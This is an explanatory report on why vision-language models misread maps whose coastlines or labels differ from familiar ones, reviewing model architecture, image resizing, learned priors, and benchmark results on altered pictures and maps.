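# Why vision-language models misread unusual maps, and what this shows about reliance on training data

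## How a vision-language model reads a map, and what counts as an error from expectation

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about maps. Developers train them on very large collections of text and pictures, from which the models learn a good deal of geography. That knowledge usually helps, but it can lead to a wrong answer when a map shows a coast that differs from the familiar one.

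Suppose someone takes a map of a well-known coast, paints sea over a peninsula, and marks the spot with a red dot. They then ask the model, "Is there land at the marked point?" The model answers yes, and perhaps names the peninsula. That answer is wrong for the altered map, although it would be right for the real coast.

An error like this has three main explanations. The model's learned expectations may override the image. The model may register fine spatial detail too poorly to detect the change. Or the picture may be hard to make out, and the answer may be a reasonable inference from prior knowledge. No published experiment appears to have altered coastlines under controlled conditions, so much of the evidence comes from other pictures, such as animals with an extra leg or logos with an extra stripe. Whether this evidence applies to maps is debatable.

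### From pixels to an answer

Most current vision-language models have three parts. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a typical design: a vision encoder, which turns the image into numerical vectors; a small network, which converts those vectors into a form the language model can use; and the language model itself. The report calls the small network a merger, while other researchers call it a projector or connector.

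The software first resizes the map and then cuts it into small squares called patches. In Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google DeepMind, each patch measures 16 by 16 pixels (Gemma Team, 2026, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*). The encoder processes all the patches together and produces a vector for each. Gemma 4 then pools every block of three by three vectors into one, so the language model receives a single vector, or visual token, for each area of 48 by 48 pixels. Qwen3-VL merges blocks of two by two.

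Next comes the projection into the language model. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write the whole chain as one expression:

VLM(x, σ) = LM(FLAT(CONN(ψ(x)), φ(σ)))

Here x is the image and σ is the text of the question. The vision encoder ψ turns the image into vectors, and the connector CONN fits them to the language model. The function φ turns the text into vectors, and FLAT joins the two sets into one sequence for the language model, LM. In Qwen2.5-VL, the predecessor of Qwen3-VL, the image vectors enter the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token" (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026).

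The language model then computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), selects one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. In the coast example, the first token largely determines the answer, because once "Yes" is in the sequence, a fluent sentence about the peninsula is likely to follow.

Some models depart from this design, including the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, which has no vision encoder and passes its 48-by-48-pixel patches through a single matrix multiplication. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) notes that Google has not disclosed the architecture of its commercial Gemini models. Their programming interface does let users choose 280, 560 or 1,120 visual tokens per image.

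### Where detail can go missing

Loss is easiest to establish at the resizing stage, because developers publish their resizing rules. Suppose the map measures 2,000 by 1,500 pixels and the erased peninsula was 60 pixels wide. The table shows the results of applying the rules from the Gemma Team, Anthropic's *Vision* guide for its Claude models, and OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra to that map.

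| Model and setting | Map after resizing (pixels) | Squares covering the map | Side of one square (pixels) | Width of the peninsula (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, limit of 280 tokens | 912 × 672 | 266 | 48 | 27 |
| Gemma 4, limit of 1,120 tokens | 1,824 × 1,344 | 1,064 | 48 | 55 |
| Claude, standard resolution | 1,269 × 952 | 1,564 | 28 | 38 |
| Claude, high resolution | 2,000 × 1,500 | 3,888 | 28 | 60 |
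| GPT-6 Astra, low detail | 512 × 384 | 192 | 32 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra, original detail | 2,000 × 1,500 | 2,961 | 32 | 60 |

A feature narrower than one square is not necessarily lost, since a vector can hold a fair amount of information about the pixels it covers. But the feature shares that vector with everything else in the square. The Gemma Team's scores give some idea of how much this affects accuracy. When the limit fell from 1,120 tokens to 280, the largest Gemma 4 model dropped from 92.0 to 82.8 on InfographicVQA, a test on dense graphics, but only from 76.9 to 75.8 on MMMU Pro, a more general test of reasoning about images. A question about one small stretch of coast is probably more like those in InfographicVQA.

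The evidence on whether the projection loses information is mixed. In three open models, Li and colleagues compared each image's nearest neighbors, the images with the most similar vectors, before and after this step. Roughly half of the neighbors changed in two of the models, and nearly 90% changed in Qwen2.5-VL. The researchers also trained a network to reconstruct the original vectors from the projected ones, and found that poorly reconstructed patches helped predict where models would answer wrongly. But a change in neighbors does not necessarily mean that information was lost. When they searched a collection of bird photographs for matching species, the first result was right 10.65% of the time with Qwen2.5-VL's projected vectors and 4.23% with its original ones.

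Other work suggests a smaller loss. *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that performance drops by less than 2% across the projection in a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model, an older open design. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) describes simple classifiers trained on the vectors before and after projection for tasks such as judging whether two circles overlap. The vectors contained most of the needed information at both points, although the complete models often failed the tasks. So a detail can reach the language model intact and still not affect the answer.

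### Where a prior can enter

A prior is what the model's training data leads it to expect before it processes the image. Part of it comes from text alone. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models learn visual facts from writing, such as the US flag having 50 stars. The location of a famous peninsula is the same kind of fact.

In its image training data, the Qwen Team samples prominent entities, including landmarks, more heavily than rare ones so that the model sees enough examples to recognize them well. This likely also strengthens the model's prior for the places users are most likely to ask about, though the team did not test this effect.

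A vision-language model learns largely by predicting the next token of text that accompanies images. Much of that text is predictable without the images, so the model can learn to give answers that depend little on the picture. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, measured how much the image helps by computing the prediction error, or loss, on the same text under three conditions: with the real image, with the image's patches shuffled, and with a plain gray image. The difference between the gray and real losses is the image's total contribution. The shuffled loss divides that contribution into information that survives when the patches are out of order, such as colors and textures, and layout information, which depends on their arrangement.

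On document images, the loss of a small model without a vision encoder fell from 2.35 to 1.52 nats between 1 billion and 40 billion training tokens. Replacing the document with the gray image never raised the loss by more than 0.11 nats, so nearly all of the improvement came from predicting language better. Layout information started close to zero and grew slowly, and the course of a coastline is largely layout information.

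These were research models with at most about a billion parameters, so the result does not transfer directly to commercial systems. Ge and colleagues applied the same measurement to three families of larger public models without encoders, including Gemma 4 12B. They found 0.53 to 0.76 nats of layout information on the same documents, compared with 0.04 to 0.07 in their own models. Production models learn to use the arrangement of an image. The study shows only that a falling loss is weak evidence that a model has learned to do this.

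### Three errors that look alike

The visual evidence is what the image shows. On an ordinary map of a real coast, the prior and the visual evidence agree, so a correct answer may come from either. Researchers therefore use an altered image, which many papers call a counterfactual image, whose correct answer differs from the usual one. In a paired test, they ask the model the same question about the ordinary image and its altered version.

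A test question has to be clearly about the picture. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) tested three older models on altered pictures, such as one of a blue strawberry. Asked what color "this" strawberry was, the models were right more than 80% of the time, so priors do not always override the picture. Asked what color "most" strawberries are, they often wrongly gave the color in the picture. One of the three, LLaVA-Next, scored 84% on such general color questions with an ordinary picture and 38% with an altered one. On a map test, a question about "the coast" could mean the real coast or the one drawn, so it is clearer to ask, "On this map, is there land at the marked point?"

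Suppose the model has to describe the area around the red dot. If it names the missing peninsula, it makes a prior-following error, which is an answer that is wrong for the altered image but would have been right for the ordinary one. If it reports a narrow spit of land because it confused the dot's position with a nearby headland, the error is misperception, since the answer comes from the image but misreads it. If it describes a lighthouse on a small island that exists neither on the map nor on the real coast, the error is invention.

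A yes-or-no question hides these distinctions. On the altered map the right answer is "no", so the only wrong answer is "yes", which is also the correct answer for the ordinary map. Any error therefore looks like a prior-following error, whatever caused it. Some models also lean toward "yes" in general, which is why Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) left such questions out of their test in *CounterCount*. For maps, a better question would be how many peninsulas lie between two labeled towns.

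### Accuracy and the prior-following rate

In another invented example, a model is asked a question with several possible answers about each of 100 altered maps. It answers 20 correctly, gives the ordinary answer for 70 and says something else for 10. Its accuracy is 20%, and its prior-following rate, the share of all altered images that receive the ordinary answer, is 70%. Vo and colleagues call this measure the "bias rate".

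Accuracy alone doesn't show why a model misreads maps. A second model might also answer 20 maps correctly, but give the ordinary answer for only 10 and various other wrong counts for the remaining 70. This model seems unable to count peninsulas, and a sharper image might help it, whereas the first model consistently errs toward the count for the familiar coast.

Accuracy on ordinary images is no better a guide, because recalling the usual answer and reading the image give the same result. Alzahrani and colleagues built 554 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary version and one altered to show an unusual number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy of 16 models on the ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones. Gemma 4 31B scored higher on the altered pictures, at 64.6%.

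The two published tests below report both measures. Neither uses maps of coasts.

| Test | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, altered images | Prior-following rate | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues, five models | 100% | 17.05% | 75.70% | about 7% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues, 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% | 39.1% | 11.4% |

In the second test, about 77% of the errors matched the ordinary answer. The questions had four options, so that share would have been about 33% if the errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong ones. People who saw the same altered pictures for a few seconds got 97.5% right by majority vote, so the pictures were not hard to make out. The prior-following rate was 64% to 67% when the editors had removed a part, and 22% to 36% when they had added one. Nobody seems to have tested whether this pattern holds for maps, but if it does, an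 erased peninsula would be harder for models than an added one.

A high prior-following rate does not prove that a prior overrode clear visual evidence. Many of the pictures used by Vo and colleagues show an animal with one extra leg, and a model that miscounts by one will sometimes give the familiar number by accident. The erased peninsula is ambiguous too, because a model would answer that there is land at the dot whether it failed to detect the change or detected it and answered from memory anyway. That answer might even be reasonable if altered maps are rare and the image is unclear. Identifying the mechanism behind the answers takes further tests.

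### Honest maps of unfamiliar coasts

Paleogeographic maps, which reconstruct the land and sea of the distant past, show coasts that can look wrong even though nobody has tampered with them. Bonner, Arthurs and colleagues (2023), in *Paleogeographic Maps*, note that such maps "conflict with the viewer's perception of modern Earth". They showed 110 museum and park visitors reconstructions of the western United States about 80 million years ago, with a sea running through the interior and modern state boundaries drawn on top. After a short explanation, 95% of the visitors could distinguish land from water, though only 41% mentioned a shoreline feature such as a bay or beach. The state boundaries could help a vision-language model identify the region, but they are also a strong cue for the modern coast and could mislead it. Museums generally display such maps without a legend.

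Flood maps and projections of sea-level rise show water where today's maps show land. A question such as "Is this town on the coast?" then has one answer for the present and another for the projection, so an evaluator has to specify which one counts.

Models often misread maps of reclaimed land because the map and the model's knowledge date from different times. A 1930 map of the Netherlands shows mostly open water where the province of Flevoland now lies, so an answer from present-day knowledge would be wrong. The map can also be newer than the model's knowledge. The Gemma Team gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemma 4's training data, and a current map may show a shoreline that did not exist then.

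A fictional map that redraws a real coast works like an altered image. A map of a wholly invented continent has no ordinary version, so the model has no ordinary answer to fall back on and the prior-following rate does not apply. General geographic patterns, such as rivers reaching the sea and ports lying on bays, can still influence what the model reports.

A south-up map shows the usual coastline rotated 180 degrees, so west is on the right. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that their models can misread rotated images. South-up maps pose a slightly different problem because their labels are usually upright and only the geography is rotated. A model that places the western shore on the left has followed the convention of most maps in its training data and misdescribed the south-up map.

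## What tests with maps have found

There is no known published test of redrawn coastlines or borders, so the nearest evidence from maps comes from tests that change something else. Researchers have put false names on US states, moved data from one state to another, replaced a familiar country with anonymous counties, and withheld the map.

These tests are still useful. Learned expectations can override the map only if models have learned the coastline fairly well. If the cause is poor vision, models should also misread maps of places they cannot recognize. There is some evidence on both points.

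### How much of the coastline models have learned

An informal experiment tested language models' knowledge of coastlines without showing them a map. The experimenter chose points at regular intervals across the globe, usually two degrees apart, and asked a range of models about each point separately, to see whether they placed it over land or water. For each point, the model's probabilities for the words "Land" and "Water" set the shade of one pixel in a map of the world. For models whose developers do not release these probabilities, the experimenter repeated each question, usually four times, and counted the answers.

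The smallest model in the Qwen2.5 family, with 500 million parameters, placed land everywhere. The 7-billion-parameter model produced separate blobs for the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania, and the best of the large models produced recognizable continents. The blobs had smooth edges. If the smaller models had only memorized the coordinates of cities, their maps would likely have shown spots of land around those cities instead, so they had probably learned roughly where the landmasses lie. Many of the better maps showed New Zealand as a separate landmass but still joined Madagascar to Africa.

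Two degrees of latitude is about 220 kilometers, and Cape Cod would fit inside a single cell of that grid. So the experiment is evidence that large models have learned the outlines of the continents, but not that they have learned any particular peninsula. It may also understate what they have learned, since a person who can sketch Italy from memory might do badly on questions about latitude and longitude. Further training also affects the results, as a version of Qwen2.5 specialized for programming produced a much worse map than the general version built from the same base model.

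What a model learned about a place in training can influence how it reads a map only if it recognizes the place. Labels are usually enough for this, and a distinctive outline may be too. A simple check is to show the model an unlabeled outline and ask which country it is. A correct answer means that the model connects the shape with the name, but not that it has registered the shape in detail, since a crude boot is enough to identify Italy. A model could correctly name a country from an outline with a peninsula missing, then describe the peninsula as if it were there.

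Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed the maps in *Do Maps Still Matter for Machines* to prevent this kind of recognition. They used counties from several countries instead of states or provinces, because counties are smaller and more numerous and so harder to identify from their outlines. They also simplified each county to a polygon with at most eight corners, mainly to keep the maps clear.

### Familiar states with the wrong names or data

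*MAPWise* (Mukhopadhyay, Rajgaria and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing altered maps. It contains about 3,000 questions on choropleth maps of the United States, India and China, which shade regions by a value such as income or vaccination rate. The researchers sampled 240 of the US questions, spread over 90 maps, and made three altered versions of each map.

In one version, every state has an imaginary name, so Alabama becomes Aquilis and Arkansas becomes Davina. The prompt includes a dictionary of the new names and tells the model to use it. In another, real names move to the wrong states, so Alabama is labeled Montana. In the last, the names are correct but the values move, so a state that was dark on the original map may be pale. The state shapes and coastline are the same in every version.

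The table shows the percentage scores of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. For lists, recall is the share of the correct states that the model named, and precision is the share of the states it named that were correct.

| Version of the map | Yes or no | Single word | Count | Value range | List, precision | List, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.18 | 35.42 | 20.00 | 35.42 | 47.52 | 60.20 |
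| Imaginary names | 53.06 | 23.96 | 11.11 | 35.42 | 24.86 | 38.27 |
| Shuffled names | 63.27 | 25.00 | 22.22 | 37.50 | 18.84 | 25.68 |
| Jumbled values | 53.06 | 30.21 | 31.11 | 40.63 | 39.88 | 45.41 |

The largest drop was in the lists, where the model has to name several states. Recall there fell by more than half when the names on the map were shuffled. This would be expected if the model identified each state by its shape and position and gave its real name, ignoring the label. The same study makes this explanation more plausible, because removing the labels from ordinary maps had a much smaller effect. Gemini's recall for lists went from 45.11% to 46.21% on maps of India and from 51.43% to 44.04% on US maps, so it could often identify a state without a label.

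Mukhopadhyay and colleagues attribute the drop partly to internal knowledge and partly to the models making up names. The open models made up names especially often. Idefics2 fell from 47.79% recall to zero when the states had imaginary names. When the researchers read the answers, they found that these models would begin to reason about the question and then almost always invent the names. The published scores do not separate real names from those the models invented, so we cannot calculate a prior-following rate from them.

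The dictionary gives the model an extra task, looking up each state in a long list, and a model that saw the map perfectly could still fail at that. It also shows the model the real names just when the model has to avoid them. Shuffled names make some questions ambiguous. For a question about which states border Canada, the answer depends on whether "Montana" means the place with that label or the place in the northwest. People might hesitate over this too, but the study's human scores come only from ordinary maps.

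Some of the other scores rose on the altered maps, which is less surprising given how few questions there were. The percentages imply between 45 and 50 questions of each type, so one question is worth about two percentage points. Gemini's rise on yes-or-no questions with shuffled names, from 59.18% to 63.27%, amounts to two questions. Random guessing on 49 such questions would produce a score between 36% and 64% about 95% of the time, and all four of Gemini's yes-or-no scores fall in that range. The larger rise in counting, from 20.00% to 31.11% on the jumbled maps, amounts to five questions.

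Repeating the test might change the scores as well. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran about a hundred everyday tasks on current models once a day in the second half of August 2026. Scores shifted enough from day to day to change the models' ranking.

The drop in list recall is too large and too consistent for such variation to explain. Both kinds of name change lowered recall in every model tested. With a second prompt that spelled out the steps of the task, shuffling the names lowered Gemini's recall even more, from 63.27% to 9.52%. GPT-4o's scores show the same pattern but are hard to trust. They are about two points above Gemini's in nearly every cell, and its counting scores, unlike the other models', do not correspond to any whole number of correct answers out of 45.

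Of the three changes, jumbling the values is the most similar to the altered images in the previous section, because the places are right and only the content is unusual. It lowered Gemini's list recall by about 15 points. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues take this as a sign that models associate particular values with particular states. But real statistics tend to form regional clusters, and jumbling breaks them up, which may make a map harder for anyone to read. When Wei and colleagues gave 22 models both a map and its underlying data, median accuracy was 65.6% for maps with clustered values and 54.0% for maps with random ones. The regions were anonymous, so the models had no statistics to remember. Some of Gemini's drop could therefore be due to the loss of clusters rather than to learned associations between values and states.

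These results are also old. A preprint of the study appeared in 2024, and developers have since replaced all the models it tested several times. The tests show that models of that period often failed to use the names printed on a map when those names were unfamiliar or misplaced. Whether current models still do this is an open question, but testing them would take fairly little work.

### Reading maps with nothing to remember

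The benchmark from Wei and colleagues gives a good idea of how well models read maps when they can rely very little on memory. It contains 2,400 choropleth maps and 12,000 multiple-choice questions. Each map shows between 15 and 40 counties, labeled with random two-letter codes and shaded according to values the researchers themselves assigned. The questions ask, for example, which of two regions has the higher value, whether they touch, or how many clusters of high values there are.

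The researchers gave the models the map alone, the underlying data alone, or both. The data was a text file of boundary coordinates and each region's value. The table gives overall accuracy in percent for five of the 22 models they tested between February and April 2026.

| Model | Map only | Data only | Map and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.3 | 78.7 | 83.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.1 | 67.2 | 77.8 |
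| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.1 | 73.8 | 73.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46.9 | 60.8 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.5 | 74.7 | 76.0 |

Guessing would give about 28%. Four geographic information science students answered questions on a sample of 600 maps and averaged 92.9% with the map alone. They had taken cartography courses, so other people might do somewhat worse, but the gap between the students and the models is very large.

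Much of the difficulty is in getting information from the image. On the simplest questions, which ask for the value of a region or the region with a given value, GPT-5.5 scored 99.9% when given the data but 42.8% when given the map, so the questions themselves were clearly not too hard for it. This type was also the hardest for the students, who scored 83.7%, probably because it requires matching a shade to the legend.

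Questions about coastlines do not require such matching. The most similar questions in the benchmark are about direction and adjacency, and the best models did better on these. Kimi K2.5 scored 85.4% from the map alone and Gemini 3.5 Flash 82.5%, compared with 96.2% for the students. But Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60.2% and GPT-5.5 57.6%. A model that cannot reliably tell whether two labeled regions touch may well overlook a missing peninsula for reasons unrelated to memory, so a test of altered coasts would have to be a paired test.

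Wei and colleagues also tried different prompts with Kimi K2.5. When they asked it to write out its reasoning before answering (a chain of thought), its score with the map alone fell from 63.1% to 56.9%, while its score with the data alone hardly changed, going from 67.2% to 68.0%. They suggest that an early error in reading the picture carries through the rest of the reasoning, although they did not test this. A more elaborate prompt, which had the model produce three candidate answers and then choose among them, raised the map-only score to 68.2% but used about five times as many tokens as a direct answer.

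This result comes from only one model, but it is relevant to the tests with renamed states because all the scores in the first table come from a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The tests with the original maps used the same prompt, so the comparison between versions is fair, but scores might have been higher overall without that instruction.

### What a familiar base map adds

If prior knowledge influences how models read maps, they should perform differently on real places than on anonymous ones. Wei and colleagues checked this by repeating their test on two models with real US administrative units and realistic names. The figures are again overall accuracy in percent.

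| Model and base map | Map only | Data only | Map and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, anonymous | 63.1 | 67.2 | 77.8 |
| Kimi K2.5, United States | 71.9 | 76.2 | 84.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, anonymous | 46.9 | 60.8 | 64.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, United States | 52.7 | 60.4 | 60.4 |

Kimi did better on the US maps in every condition, which the researchers attributed to its knowledge of US geography. This is plausible, because a model that has learned that Kansas borders Colorado can answer a question about the two states without tracing their shared boundary. The values on the maps were artificial, so this knowledge could help with questions about position but not about which region was darker.

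However, the base map and the names changed together. Real names replaced the two-letter codes, and a language model may track "Kansas" more easily than "QF" regardless of what it has learned about Kansas. The new units may also have had simpler shapes or larger areas, which would make them easier to read even without any knowledge of the country. Kimi gained 9.0 points when given only the data and 8.8 when given only the map, so the gain was not specific to the picture. By comparison, switching the prompt from Chinese to English raised Kimi's map-only score on the anonymous maps by 3.8 points.

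Familiarity does not help every model in every condition. InternVL3.5-8B gained 5.8 points on the US maps when it had only the picture, but lost 4.5 when it also had the data. The reason is unclear, though Wei and colleagues suggest that real place names may have distracted the model.

A cleaner comparison would use the same US map twice, once with real names and once with codes, so that any difference in results would come from the labels. Some outlines, such as Florida's, would still be recognizable without names. To measure what the outlines contribute, researchers would also have to change the shapes, which would be close to a test of altered coastlines.

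Even a clean comparison of this kind would measure only how much prior knowledge helps when it agrees with the map. A model that does much better on maps of familiar places might be more likely to misread unusual maps of them, or it might use its memory only for details it cannot make out in the picture. The size of the improvement does not show how the model would handle a conflict between its memory and the map.

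### Taking the map away

Another way to measure the prior is to ask questions about a map without showing it. For *MAPVERSE*, Bhat, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) collected 1,025 real maps from news sites, weather services and educational pages, and more than 50 annotators wrote 11,837 questions about them. The researchers asked ten models these questions with and without the image, to find out whether the models had seen the maps in training and could answer from memory. The table shows the scores in percent for Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o.

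| Type of question | Gemini 2.5, with map | Gemini 2.5, without | GPT-4o, with map | GPT-4o, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 80.0 | 62.9 | 75.8 | 62.2 |
| Single name or label | 36.2 | 3.8 | 32.7 | 6.0 |
| Count | 37.6 | 5.2 | 27.5 | 2.4 |
| Ranking | 57.9 | 21.7 | 57.2 | 44.4 |
| Multi-step reasoning | 49.0 | 14.1 | 31.7 | 20.3 |

Without the map, the models could answer almost none of the questions about names and counts correctly. Bhat and colleagues conclude that memorization plays a limited role in the benchmark. The yes-or-no questions are the exception, and the researchers think some of these may be easy or answerable from general knowledge. Another possible explanation is that a little over 60% of the correct answers were the same word and the models mostly gave that word. That could explain why all ten models, despite their very different abilities, scored between 61.2%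 and 63.0% without the map, and it would make a score of 63% very weak evidence of geographic knowledge.

The low scores on the other questions do not rule out an influence from priors either. One of the maps shows rainfall in Vietnam, and the question is which provincial capitals get less than the map's average. Without the image, nothing in the prompt indicates that the question is about Vietnam. With the image, the model can read the place names and draw on anything it learned about rainfall there during training. Removing the image therefore removes both the map's new information and the cues that may help the model use its prior knowledge. A stricter test would remove the picture but keep the title and place names in the prompt.

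In the same study, Bhat and colleagues also tested one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on damaged maps. They added random noise, lowered the resolution, or covered a tenth of the map with a black rectangle. The rectangle did less harm than black dots scattered over a tenth of the pixels. A randomly placed rectangle will often miss the part of the map that matters, so this result is weak evidence that the model filled in the covered part from memory. Damaging a map is also different from altering it, because a black patch over a peninsula only removes evidence, while painting sea there gives the model evidence that the peninsula is absent.

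### Two maps that disagree

In the tests described so far, a map could conflict only with what the model had learned. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026) examines conflicts between two maps of invented places. It uses the Map Task corpus, a collection of recorded dialogues from 1991. In each dialogue, one person describes a route so that another can draw it, but their maps differ slightly. A landmark may be missing from one map or appear on it twice.

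These differences cause misunderstandings. In one case, the map of the person giving directions shows two parked vans, while the listener's map shows only one. The speaker says "the parked van" and means the upper one, but the listener thinks of the lower one. The researchers took 13,077 expressions like this from 128 dialogues and asked models whether both people understood the expression the same way at that point. The correct answer was yes in 72.1% of cases.

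Seeing both maps raised Qwen3-VL-8B's overall accuracy from 61.4% to 73.7%. The model became much better at recognizing when the two people agreed, but its accuracy on cases where they did not agree fell from 67.7% to 51.8%. It answered yes 72.7% of the time with the maps, up from 51.5% without them. The researchers think the model treats a landmark that both people could be talking about as one they have agreed on.

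Poor vision does not seem to be the reason. When the researchers replaced the images with a written description of how the maps differed, which the model could easily read, it still overlooked many of the misunderstandings. It answered yes 71.6% of the time, and its accuracy on cases without agreement was 52.8%. Blank images, by contrast, cut the yes answers to 18.4%.

For altered maps, this suggests that showing a model a discrepancy clearly may not be enough to make the model use it. The parallel is loose, because judging a conversation is a different task from describing a coast, and the share of yes answers with the maps was close to the true share. The effect also varied between models. Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma 3 4B also answered yes more often with the maps, but Qwen3-VL-4B's share of yes answers fell from 36.8% to 22.5%. None of these models had a real coastline to rely on, so the errors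 came from a more general assumption that two people who use the same name mean the same thing.

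## The view that learned expectations override what the model sees

The Map Task dialogues were about invented places, so the models that judged them had no prior knowledge of the locations. A model shown a map of a famous coast has usually already learned something about that coast. Vo and colleagues argue that such knowledge can determine the answer even when the picture plainly contradicts it.

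Proponents of this view point to how models fail. Models answer questions about ordinary pictures almost perfectly, so they have the relevant knowledge and can handle the questions. After a small change to the picture, they nearly always fail, usually by giving the answer that fits the ordinary version. Poor vision alone should scatter their mistakes over many different answers. The low scores in MAPWise on maps with misplaced state names are consistent with this view, but most of the evidence comes from pictures of things other than maps.

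### Familiar pictures with one change

Vo and colleagues built a benchmark called VLMBias, which contains 464 pictures at three sizes each. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to list 100 well-known animal species, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate a side view of each and then add one leg. After checking the results by hand, they kept 23 birds with three clearly visible legs and 68 mammals with five. Image generators also made the altered logos, such as a shoe with a fourth Adidas stripe. The researchers drew everything else with code, which let them control each change exactly.

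The questions are neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The main test covered five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The researchers later added GPT-5. All six models are from 2025. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Subject | Change to the picture | Images, all sizes | Average of five models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 273 | 2.12 | 4.76 |
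| Car and shoe logos | Different number of stripes, circles or other parts | 207 | 6.13 | 14.95 |
| National flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 120 | 9.25 | 25.83 |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 144 | 26.25 | 84.72 |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 84 | 2.26 | 18.15 |
| Optical illusions | Famous answer no longer true (half of the images) | 396 | 50.87 | 48.48 |
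| Invented grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 168 | 22.44 | 18.15 |

The five models correctly answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures. When the pictures were altered, they counted the legs correctly for only 1.01% of the birds and 2.50% of the mammals. In 94.14% of their wrong answers about animals, they gave the animal's usual number of legs. They scored 17.57% on altered shoe logos and 0.44% on altered car logos.

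The errors were also stable. Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 five times on the whole benchmark, and on average each model gave its most common answer about 93% of the time. Random misreadings would probably have varied more. The two models reported 91% confidence on average, but they were right only about 18% of the time.

The overall average of 17.05% combines different kinds of tests. The illusion questions have yes-or-no answers, and half of the illusion images are unaltered, so a model can score 50% without using the images. Excluding these questions, the average is about 11%.

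The invented grids are a different kind of exception. Each cell contains some circles or tally marks, and the number rises regularly from the edge to the center, except in one cell. The models could not have memorized these patterns, because the researchers made them up. Even so, 56.02% of the wrong answers were the number that would have continued the pattern. A model can therefore give an expected answer based on the rest of the image, without relying on anything it learned about the subject.

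### Scores of newer models

GPT-5 averaged 30.72% on VLMBias and gave the familiar answer 57.36% of the time. Most of its improvement came from the chess pieces, and it still got fewer than one in twenty animals right. Grok 4, another 2025 model, scored 17.71%.

Accuracy depends heavily on the test, so scores from other tests are hard to compare with these. The models that Alzahrani and colleagues tested, some of them from 2026, got about half of the altered pictures right. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 got 93.2% of the original counting images right but only 15.1% of the altered ones, about half its average on VLMBias.

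In *SABRE*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) made 100 new pictures of objects with an unusual number of parts, such as a chair with five legs. Six recent models scored between 14% and 26% on them. But the researchers had first discarded every picture that Gemini 3.5 Flash read correctly, so the low scores are weak evidence of how often models fail on altered pictures in general.

### Cues that bring out the familiar answer

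If recognizing the subject causes the errors, making the subject easier to recognize should cause more errors. Vo and colleagues tested this by adding the subject's name above each picture, for instance "Adidas" above the four-striped logo. Average accuracy fell from 17.05% to 12.56%, and o3 and o4-mini each lost more than six percentage points.

The researchers also removed the backgrounds, so that a model saw a logo without the shoe. Accuracy rose to 38.14%, and the prior-following rate fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. The researchers conclude that the background prompts the model to give the familiar answer.

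This conclusion has two problems. First, familiar answers fell by about 41 percentage points, but correct answers rose by only 21. Other wrong answers made up the difference, so many models still could not count the parts once they stopped giving the usual number. Second, removing the background also makes the parts easier to find, which would help a model with poor vision.

Alzahrani and colleagues ran a cleaner version of this test, keeping the parts to be counted sharp and blurring everything else, including the rest of the animal or object. Accuracy on altered pictures rose by 4.3 points on average, and the prior-following rate fell by 4.8. This supports the view, but the effect is small. It might have been larger if the blur had hidden the subject completely, since a sharp leg or feather can still reveal that the subject is a bird. In a separate test, replacing a name such as "parrot"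 in the question with "animal" made almost no difference, so the models must have recognized the subject from the picture.

The relationship between model size and reliance on learned expectations also seems to vary across model families. Vo and colleagues found that larger open models followed the prior more often, and they suggest that a model with more knowledge is more biased. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, for example, the rate was 52.56% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 67.94% for the 72-billion-parameter one. But in most of the newer families that Alzahrani and colleagues tested, larger models followed the prior less often and were more accurate.

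### Telling the models to look

Vo and colleagues tried several ways to make models rely on the image. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and use only what was visible raised average accuracy by 1.87 points. Asking them to double-check their answers raised it by 2.70 points.

Before each question about an animal, the researchers next showed two models two correctly labeled pictures, one of an animal with four legs and one of an animal with five. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 25.27%, while o4-mini's rose only from 0.18% to 1.84%. In some responses, o4-mini questioned whether the labels were right. In the strongest version of the test, the researchers added to the labels that someone had verified the count, and told the model that the animal it was asked about had an unusual number of legs.

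| Prompt | o4-mini, correct | o4-mini, usual number | GPT-4.1, correct | GPT-4.1, usual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.18 | 97.25 | 9.52 | 79.67 |
| Two labeled examples | 1.84 | 80.51 | 25.27 | 70.70 |
| Examples, verified labels and hint | 8.30 | 13.04 | 60.81 | 30.40 |

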